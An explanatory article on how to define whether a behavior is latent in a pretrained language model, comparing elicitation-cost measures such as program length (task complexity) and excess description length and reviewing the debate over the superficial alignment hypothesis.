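# Defining latent behaviors by the cost of eliciting them from a pretrained model

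## What it means to say a behavior is already in a pretrained model

People often say that a behavior, such as solving school mathematics problems or writing malicious code, was "already in" a language model after pretraining, and that later training only brought it out. Nobody can check this claim as stated, because being "in" a model has no agreed meaning. Elicitation cost is a proposed measure of how far a model is from showing a behavior that it does not show by default. It is the number of examples, trained parameters, sampled answers or bits of information needed to make the behavior appear reliably.

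### Training and prompting a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To generate text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

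The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result, called a pretrained model or base model, only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it, but it may also produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in the training text.

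Post-training is all the training done after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a chosen dataset, typically prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a scoring procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the others. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Both methods change the model's weights, but prompting does not. A prompt is the text that the model continues, and a user can include instructions or a few worked examples in it.

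### Capability and tendency

A model's capabilities are what it can do when pushed, and its tendencies are what it is inclined to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who call tendencies "propensities", describe a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but often doesn't produce the best allocation because it is biased by gender or age. They argue that more capability never hurts performance, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a model that is reckless or a little too cautious won't choose it.

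*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, was an early work to measure the gap between what a model can do and what it tends to do. When the researchers put subtle bugs in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it could, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Pretraining rewards text that fits what came before, and buggy code tends to follow buggy code. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

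Either one can be latent, meaning that the model does not show it by default but someone can elicit it at a stated cost.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the claim that a behavior is already in a pretrained model is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, meaning post-training that fits a model to its users, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou, Liu and colleagues inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

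To test this idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or selected the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts, and rated its response equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

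The LIMA paper does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and its experiment did not need a definition. Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis's corollary, which involves only counting training examples and human votes. They then relied on intuition to infer the hypothesis itself, reasoning that 1,000 examples seem too few to teach a model much, so whatever it does well afterwards must have been there before. Because the hypothesis is vague, a forum critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues against the corollary instead, partly on the ground that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues could not have borrowed a settled definition either, since the philosophers Harding and Sharadin found in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the field had not examined what it means for a model to have a capability.

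*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the consequences of this gap. Some supporters of the hypothesis stressed that a few examples suffice, others that fine-tuning needs to change only a few parameters, and others that a good prompt is enough with no change to the weights. It was unclear whether these were one phenomenon or three. Critics supplied their own definitions of the undefined words and refuted the resulting version of the hypothesis.

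### Two definitions that fail

A definition based on whether a model succeeds at a task by default cannot separate a latent behavior from an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both can start from identical zero-shot performance, the score on a task posed without worked examples or further training. Suppose two models both score zero on a set of questions. Fine-tuning on twenty examples might raise one to 80 percent and leave the other at zero. Donoway and colleagues see a safety problem here, because people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while a capability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

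In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small networks until a skill from pretraining seemed to be gone. When they then trained the networks on data that required the skill, it came back within a few steps.

The opposite approach is to count a behavior as present if the model could produce it. This is far too generous. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it:

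p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last layer of the network computes each factor with softmax, which raises e to the power of each token's raw score and divides by the total. Powers of e are always positive, so neither the factors nor their product can be exactly zero. For example, a network with random weights gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it assigns a given 100-token proof a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. It could write the proof, but only in the sense that it could write any other text of that length. Many practical samplers cut off the least likely tokens, which creates true zeros, but then whether the network could write the proof depends on a sampler setting.

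Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call strict mathematical support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, "too weak" for the analysis of capabilities. They replace it with accessible support, the behaviors that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher who draws 1,000 samples will see no success about 99 times in 100. In practice, whether a behavior counts as present depends on how many attempts somebody is willing to make, and that number is part of the cost of eliciting it.

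### The general form of a cost definition

Let θ stand for the weights of a pretrained model and B for a behavior with a test that gives it a score. Let A be a class of interventions, for instance all prompts, or all fine-tuning runs of a certain kind, and let c(a) be what the intervention a uses up of some named resource. Then

cost(B, δ | θ) = min { c(a) : a in A, and the score on B after applying a to θ is at least δ }

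The elicitation cost is the smallest amount of a resource that any intervention in the class needs to bring the model up to the performance threshold δ. If no intervention in the class can reach δ, the cost is infinite. The behavior is present at budget b if the cost is at most b. This definition follows Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task when its conditional task complexity is at most b. That complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ using the model's weights. The same form of definition works for resources other than program length.

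A higher threshold can therefore never lower the cost, and a wider class of interventions can never raise it if cost is measured the same way. Whether a behavior is "present" depends on four choices as well as on the model, so anyone who claims that it is present has to state all four.

A claim that a behavior is already in a pretrained model has to specify the range of inputs. Jain and colleagues note that an 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits; beyond that it overflows and returns a wrong answer. The claim also has to specify where the tester looks for the behavior. A definition based on elicitation cost normally scores outputs, while Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability when a simple linear readout from some layer of the network recovers the right answer, whatever the model goes on to write. These two tests can give different results. In the discussion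 under Beth Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), one participant imagines a model that can use a piece of knowledge in its plans although no prompt or fine-tuning gets it to state that knowledge, much as people have skills they cannot put into words. A test of stated answers would miss this knowledge, however much prompting or fine-tuning it allowed.

Disagreement about the threshold explains part of the dispute over LIMA. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that on many tasks, a few examples do not bring a model to its best attainable score. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the paper took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples would be enough. But a model can need little adaptation to reach a good score and much more to reach its best, so this finding is compatible with LIMA's.

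Whether a capability counts as latent depends just as much on which interventions are allowed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if it takes explicit training. By that definition, anything LIMA gained from its 1,000 examples was absent from the base model if no prompt or steering could have brought it out. Zhou and colleagues took the same gains as proof that the capabilities were already present. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the network's final output layer and concluded that alignment is not entirely superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the changes to that layer.

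The budget was the last of the four to become explicit. The Codex paper counted a model as capable of a task if it could be made to do the task by prompting, or by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining had used. In 2023, Jain and colleagues wrote a similar clause into a formal definition, requiring the fine-tuning dataset to be far smaller than the pretraining dataset (|D_FT| ≪ |D_PT|). They were defining when an existing capability is relevant to a new task, not when a capability is present, but their clause still limits the budget, since without it "fine-tuning" could mean training the model all over again. Neither clause gives a number. When someone asked under Barnes's post how little fine-tuning is little enough, the reply was that nobody there had a precise definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not think a principled cutoff exists, and they report the whole curve of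 score against cost. Researchers also dispute whether any sharp line between eliciting and teaching remains once the budget can vary.

With the four choices filled in, the LIMA result is that LLaMa 65B needs at most 1,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning to produce chat responses that people judge at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. Measured in trained parameters instead, the same run was at about the maximum, because all 65 billion were free to change. The number of examples also leaves out the work of finding the intervention. Zhou and colleagues curated their examples with care and picked the final version of the model by hand, using 50 further prompts.

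If a behavior is easy to elicit from a pretrained model, that is evidence about pretraining only if the behavior would be hard to train into a network that hadn't been pretrained. For example, almost any network will learn to answer "yes" to everything after a handful of examples, so learning to do this quickly isn't evidence that the behavior came from pretraining.

### Why failed elicitation does not prove absence

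Experiments can only put an upper bound on the cost. If a researcher reaches the threshold with 500 examples, the cost is at most 500, and later results can only lower that bound. If the researcher falls short, the cost could still be 500 or less, because a different 500 examples or different training settings might work. Zhou and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of examples matters. They fine-tuned a smaller LLaMa on two sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, one filtered for quality and one unfiltered, and the filtered set gave a helpfulness score half a point higher on a six-point scale.

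Proving that a behavior is absent at budget b requires ruling out every intervention in the class that fits within b, which is rarely feasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts. When the budget is a program length, no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, even in principle, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues present their measurements as upper bounds that a shorter program might lower.

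Apparent successes also need checking. Qu warns that when there are few possible answers, a model sampled enough times will reach the right one by accident, and recommends reading some of the successful solutions to check their reasoning. An upper bound on the elicitation cost is only as reliable as the test used to identify successes. A negative result means only that no intervention the researchers tried within the class and budget reached the threshold. Its weight depends on how many they tried and how well they chose them.

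## Presence as the length of the shortest program that brings the behavior out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use program length to measure how much it takes to elicit a behavior. Prompts, training examples and trained parameters all take up space in a program, so they can be measured in the same unit.

### Tasks, programs and the information in a model

A task T has four parts: a set of possible inputs X, a set of possible outputs Y, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S that grades an output for a given input. In grade-school mathematics, the inputs and outputs are texts, and p gives some probability to questions such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average grade on inputs drawn from p:

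score_T(P) = E_{x∼p} [ S(x, P(x)) ]

The complexity of the task at threshold δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90 percent of grade-school problems, it would have to include whatever it takes to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional task complexity lets the program read a model's weights θ for free:

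C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task at that score:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest standalone program took 10 billion bits and the shortest program with access to the model took 5,000. The model would then contain almost 10 billion bits of information about the task. The difference between the two lengths cannot be negative, apart from a small constant, because a program with access to the model can ignore the weights. It also cannot exceed the compressed size of the weights by more than a constant, because a standalone program can include a compressed copy of them.

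In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest have a high C(T_δ), but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them, meaning that C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, for a fairly small b and a fairly high δ. Requiring a high C(T_δ) excludes trivial tasks, such as answering "yes" to everything, which take a very short program even without a model.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the search for a minimum

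Task complexity builds on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the single target string with a task that has a whole distribution of inputs, and they allowed the program to fall short of a perfect score. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case in which the task has no input, only one output counts as correct, and the score threshold is 1.

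Because of this link to Kolmogorov complexity, no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) notes that the proof relies on the halting problem. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. To confirm that a 5,000-bit program is the shortest, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those would still be running however long we waited, and we have no general way to know whether one of them will eventually stop with the right answer.

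Upper bounds are easier to get. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), one can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has succeeded so far, which gives a bound that improves over time. This is infeasible in practice because there are about 10¹³¹² strings of 4,358 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead build programs with existing methods for adapting models, and measure each program's length and score.

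### Three ways to write a short program

They treat the machine that runs the programs as a Python interpreter with every Python library installed. A program's length is then the size of its script plus the size of any data or parameter files it loads.

A prompt program stores a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each test question. The compression method, arithmetic coding, takes about −log₂ p bits to store a text to which the model assigns probability p. A token that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, so even a long prompt can take few bits if it is predictable. Some of the prompts held only worked examples, as many as fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte GPU. Others followed a method called URIAL and combined a handwritten explanation of the task with two examples.

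A data program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before the model answers any test question. It decompresses one batch, trains the model on it and uses the updated model to decompress the next, so examples take fewer bits to store as the model gets better at predicting them. The researchers tried subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples as well as the full dataset.

An adapter program stores the trained weights instead of the training data. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, and each added weight takes 16 bits. The variant Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, it takes q · r · (d_in + d_out) bits, where r is the rank of the adapter and q is the number of bits per value. As an extreme case, the researchers also stored complete fine-tuned models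 at 16 bits per weight.

They then plotted score against length and kept only the programs for which no other program was both as short and as high-scoring. Prompt programs were best at the shortest lengths, data programs in the middle and adapter programs at the longest. The adapter result makes sense because an adapter has a large minimum length but draws on the whole training set without having to store it. They also tried to combine two of these approaches by storing a few batches of data plus numbers that weight each batch's effect on each layer, but this did not improve the curve. They could not tell whether the curve was already close to the best possible or the method was poor.

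### Results on SmolLM3 and Olmo3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, whose names give their parameter counts in billions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the pretrained models score between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits brings Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent. A script with an empty prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement requires about 1,400 more bits, or 176 bytes. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raises Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations.

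Raising Olmo3 32B's GSM8K score another six points, to 78.4 percent, takes a program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about 275 times as long as the program for the lower score. Even the longest programs did not improve on this substantially.

The researchers also ran their methods on Olmo3 7B with random weights and on post-trained versions of the two smaller models. The table gives the best scores and, where reported, the approximate program length at which each curve levels off. IFEval tests whether an answer obeys checkable rules, such as using only lowercase letters.

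| Model | Weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | random | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | pretrained | 67.6% (5 × 10⁶ bits) | 68.5% (2.5 × 10⁷ bits) |
| SmolLM3 3B | pretrained | 58.4% (5 × 10¹⁰ bits) | 49.6% (a little over 10⁷ bits) |
| SmolLM3 3B | post-trained | 82.8% (10⁴ bits) | 70.5% (10⁴ bits) |

The random-weights row is the best evidence that the scores depend on pretraining. With the same training data and methods, a randomly initialized network makes almost no progress on GSM8K. IFEval is a weaker test because a text can avoid commas or capital letters without making sense, which probably explains why the same network scores 26.6 percent on it.

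SmolLM3's curve plateaus at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up almost exactly that much space, so this program is evidently a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that long could contain the post-trained SmolLM3, which scores 82.8 percent, without using the pretrained weights at all. This point on the curve is therefore no evidence that the pretrained model contains any information about grade-school mathematics.

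It also looks like a large overestimate. The researchers trained their complete fine-tuned models on the full dataset, and they put the GSM8K dataset at 3 × 10⁷ bits. If the run is exactly reproducible, a program that stored the data and repeated the training would produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that reaching strong performance from a pretrained model can take gigabytes, but by their own figures, megabytes seem to be enough for this task.

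After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits makes little difference to the score. For Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, the length needed to reach this plateau falls by a factor of about 500. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to explain what it means for post-training to bring out what a model learned in pretraining. On their account, strong performance was already reachable from the pretrained model, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

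There are two reasons for caution about that reading. First, the researchers point out that the post-training mix of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Post-training thus put into the weights some of the information that the program previously had to supply, which would account for part of the collapse. To separate the two effects, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, but their headline numbers come from GSM8K and IFEval. Second, their pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage. Between that point and post-training, SmolLM3 went through another 3.2 trillion tokens of what developers call mid-training, about 12.8 terabytes of text, compared with 150 gigabytes for post-training. Olmo3 7B also had 600 gigabytes of mid-training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the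 collapse in either model came from post-training.

### Objections to the hypothesis and the replies

Some critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis argue that post-training keeps improving models well after they have picked up the right style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and found that the score P rises with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a fitted constant, not a budget. Formatting errors had largely leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They also compared a model trained on 1,000 examples from the LIMA dataset with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA model got 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test right and the GSM8K model got 46.5 percent, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA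 model's response in 84.4 percent of cases. This is a serious problem for evidence based on preference votes, which the LIMA paper relied on.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program can be enough for a good score even if the best score requires a long one, and their results for Olmo3 32B fit this. This reply works, but makes the hypothesis weaker than many of its supporters took it to be, because a model can now count as superficially adaptable at a score of 70 percent but not at 90 percent.

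The reply also leaves out another of Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, in which they taught Llama-3 8B about 100 news events from after its training data ended. Fine-tuning raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about these events from 8 to 65 percent. A model that they had first trained on multi-step reasoning went from 32 to 81 percent, and did better than the base model on questions that combined a new fact with an old one (55 against 37 percent). This contradicts the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Task complexity can accommodate the result because the new facts add to the program's length, but they add little. If a short news item takes about 100 bits to encode, 100 of them take 10,000 bits, far less than the 5 million that Olmo3 7B needed to reach its best GSM8K score. A short program therefore doesn't guarantee that the model was taught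 nothing new. The definition excludes this case only because a program listing the 100 facts would also be short without the model.

Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects on different grounds. Lambert is sympathetic to the idea of elicitation and compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, from which a good team extracts far more speed over a season. One small open model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Post-training also takes a growing share of computing power. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement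 learning, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. In the November 2026 text of the book, Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues read Lambert as making the same argument about saturation and give the same answer, which addresses only part of the objection. Program length does not depend on how much computation went into finding the program, so 147,000 GPU hours could in principle produce a change to the weights that fits into a few kilobytes. Lambert's point about computing power and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' point about information can therefore both be true, but whether they are is an open question because none of the programs in their paper uses reinforcement learning.

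The objection in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* rests on changing only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. Chen and colleagues trained this layer of a base model to imitate an aligned model. For Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 3.7 to 14.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the aligned model. Averaged over two model sizes, the new last layer recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in refusing harmful requests. In one example, the base model with the new last layer set up each step of a shopping problem correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

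Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on Olmo3 7B and found that it produces programs that are neither short nor accurate. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, yet changing it affects only the final step of the computation. A short prompt can influence the computation in every layer. The failure of a new last layer therefore shows that the last layer was a bad place to intervene, but it is weak evidence about whether the rest of the network already contained what the task requires. Chen and colleagues' result is still a valid answer to their own question of how much of alignment amounts to choosing different words.

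### The missing half of the definition

Nobody can estimate C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model. The weights of any model that does the task give an upper bound, but it is enormous. Olmo3 7B is roughly 110 billion bits, and zip compression removes only about a fifth of that. Showing that a task is complex requires a lower bound, which the random-weights experiment does not provide. It shows that certain methods fail with a certain dataset, but a different standalone program might succeed.

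Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot measure I(T_δ; θ), so they state the hypothesis in terms of conditional complexity alone and assume that the tasks are complex. This assumption is plausible for grade-school mathematics and translation, because decades of work on hand-written programs produced no short program that does either well. The limitation matters more for one use they propose. They suggest that if I(T_δ; θ) is low for an unsafe task, releasing the model's weights does not make that task easier, but applying this test would require estimating I(T_δ; θ), which they cannot do.

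### Free libraries and short programs

Python libraries don't count toward the program's length, including the ones that run and train language models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library, but say they have not done so. The most specialized library they use compresses text with a language model. They also prove that changing the machine changes task complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. One machine can run another's programs through a simulator, so the constant is about the length of the simulator.

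This constant is negligible for long programs, but for short ones it can matter more than anything else. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, notes that for any sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a very compact implementation of a language model takes a few kilobytes of code, or tens of thousands of bits, which is several times the length of the 4,358-bit program.

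The constant cancels out in some comparisons. If every program needs the same code to run the model, leaving that code out does not affect which of two tasks needs the shorter program, or which of two similar models is easier to adapt. Leaving it out does affect absolute statements, such as that a task takes less than a kilobyte. It could also move the point at which data programs overtake prompt programs, because fine-tuning uses library code that prompting doesn't need.

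### How many bits a stored weight is worth

Two recent measurements suggest that 16 bits per adapter weight is far too high a count. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters, compressed them and recorded the smallest file that kept 90 percent of the improvement. For mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per value and Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters to memorize random sequences and measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be an underestimate. If similar rates hold for Olmo3 and SmolLM3, the plain LoRA programs could be 15 to 40 times shorter. The whole curve would shift by less than that, because Bayesian-LoRA already avoids some of this waste, but adapters might well become the best choice at lengths where data programs now lead.

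The results of David and colleagues also support defining cost relative to a particular model. They compared three datasets across seven models, and the order of the datasets changed with the model. Tagging financial reports took the fewest bits in six of the models, but in Qwen2.5-7B mathematics took fewer. Each adapter has to keep 90 percent of its own improvement instead of reaching a common score, so their measure is not strictly an elicitation cost.

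### The cost of finding and running the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and explicitly exclude the procedure that produced it, which can be extensive. They trained their LoRA adapters for GSM8K on 395,000 examples, none of which count toward the program's length. For IFEval they had no suitable training set, so they had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write ten candidate answers to each of 15,000 prompts. The model's developers had already trained it on such prompts with reinforcement learning. After discarding wrong answers and duplicates, they had 37,000 examples. An adapter trained on these examples may be small, but someone without access to the stronger model would have had trouble producing it.

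Program length is a good measure of how easily one person can pass on a working method, for instance by posting a prompt online, but not of how hard the method was to discover. A 40-bit password is easy to write down, but guessing it blindly can take 2⁴⁰ attempts, about a trillion. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so even the 1,400 bits that separate Olmo3 32B's short program from an empty prompt would be impossible to find by chance. Researchers find such programs because they have example data, gradients and experience with prompts.

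The measure also ignores running time, which gives odd results for tasks that brute force can solve. For example, a short program can prove theorems stated in a formal language by listing all possible proofs in order of length, checking each one and stopping at the first that works. With unlimited time it proves everything provable, so C(T_δ) is small, and I(T_δ; θ) must be small too, no matter how good the model is at mathematics. Yet nobody could wait for that program to finish, and a model that finds proofs in an hour is plainly useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) avoids this problem in a related measure of the structure in data by considering only programs that finish within a fixed time. Li and Liu's accessible support also depends on limits on search and optimization, though they offer no single way to calculate it.

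## Presence as the information a model absorbs while it is fine-tuned

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' data programs store a compressed training set, which takes up less space as the model gets better at predicting the examples. Donoway and colleagues use the same process to define a different measure, excess description length (EDL), which counts the bits of training data that a model uses to learn something that also holds for new data. Measuring program length requires searching for the shortest program, but a researcher can compute EDL from the log of an ordinary fine-tuning run and one test at the end.

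### Loss as a number of bits

A fine-tuning dataset pairs inputs with labels, for instance questions with answers. For each pair, a model with weights θ gives the correct label y some probability, and the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log₂ p_θ(y | x)

Developers try to reduce this number when they fine-tune a model. It is also the number of bits that arithmetic coding, which the prompt programs use, needs to store the label. For instance, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, storing the label takes 3 bits.

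### Sending a model by sending its training labels

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. She could send him the weights, but that might take billions of bits. Both already have the pretrained model, and they have agreed on the training algorithm, including the learning rate and the random seed. Bob has the questions in the training set but not the answers.

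Alice encodes the first answer using the pretrained model's probabilities and sends it. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model, and both train their copies on that example. Alice then encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they continue until the end of the dataset. Both copies go through the same updates, so they stay identical, and Bob ends up with Alice's model without her sending any weights. If Alice went over the data several times, Bob can do the same without receiving anything more.

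This method is prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", which the statistician A. P. Dawid developed in 1984. Its total cost for n examples is

MDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), for i from 1 to n

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after i − 1 examples. MDL is short for minimum description length. The model has to predict each answer before training on it, so memorizing answers does not lower the cost unless it helps with later ones.

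### Excess description length

MDL includes details that no amount of training would make predictable. If every question has two equally good answers and the dataset contains one of them at random, each label costs at least one bit, and a million labels cost at least a million bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would still need for n new examples:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test(θ*)

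θ* denotes the final weights, and L_test denotes the average loss on test examples from the same source as the training data. EDL is the area between the loss curve for the first pass through the training data and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

Imagine two behaviors that both start at 3 bits of loss per example and end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. For one, the loss falls in a straight line over the first 10 examples and then stays at 1 bit. For the other, it falls in a straight line over all 1,000.

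| Loss falls over | MDL | n × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first 10 examples | 1,011 bits | 1,000 bits | 11 bits |
| all 1,000 examples | 2,001 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,001 bits |

A test before and after training gives the same results for both behaviors, yet their EDL differs by a factor of almost 100.

If training never makes the model worse on average at predicting new data, the expected EDL cannot be negative. The improvement in loss also sets limits on it. EDL adds up how much worse the model was before each example than at the end, and the first of these terms is the whole improvement. On average, then,

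EDL / n ≤ L(θ₀) − L(θ*) ≤ EDL

An improvement of 2 bits per example over 1,000 examples can have an EDL anywhere from 2 bits, if one example produces the whole improvement, to 2,000 bits, if the model improves only after its first pass through the data.

A low EDL is not enough to show that a behavior was latent. If we stopped training the slow learner in the table after 10 examples, its loss would have fallen only from 3 to 2.98 bits and its EDL would be about 0.1 bits, because it would have learned almost nothing. A model that was already good at the task would also have a low EDL. To use EDL as an elicitation cost, we need the smallest EDL among the fine-tuning runs that reach the performance threshold δ. The EDL of any run that reaches δ is an upper bound on that cost.

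### Other measures based on the same area

EDL is a practical version of surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and co-workers proposed in 2021. SDL subtracts n times the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is unknown for realistic language tasks. EDL instead uses the loss the trained model actually reaches, which cannot be lower, so EDL is never larger than SDL. The two are equal if training finds the best possible model.

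One can instead subtract the final model's loss on the training labels, which gives the prequential regret. This differs from EDL most when a model memorizes. Suppose the labels are 1,000 coin flips and the model eventually memorizes them all. Sending them took 1,000 bits and the final training loss is zero, so the regret is 1,000 bits. The EDL is zero or negative, because memorizing those flips doesn't help the model predict new ones.

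Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly. Earlier researchers had argued informally that a prequential code "contains" the model, although Alice sends only encoded labels, not weights. The theorem makes this idea precise for regret but does not cover EDL. Yang and colleagues note that EDL depends on a test set, so it does not measure a model's complexity from the training side alone. This is a drawback for their purpose but an advantage for judging whether a behavior was latent, since memorized answers should not count as a behavior.

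Other papers arrive at much the same area from different starting points. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats it as the number of bits used to describe the final model, so that a simple model is one that a network learns quickly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as a rough estimate of how much structure a learner with limited computing power extracts from data. The area is therefore a natural measure of learning, but using it to test for latent behavior requires further argument.

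### What EDL looks like for simple learners

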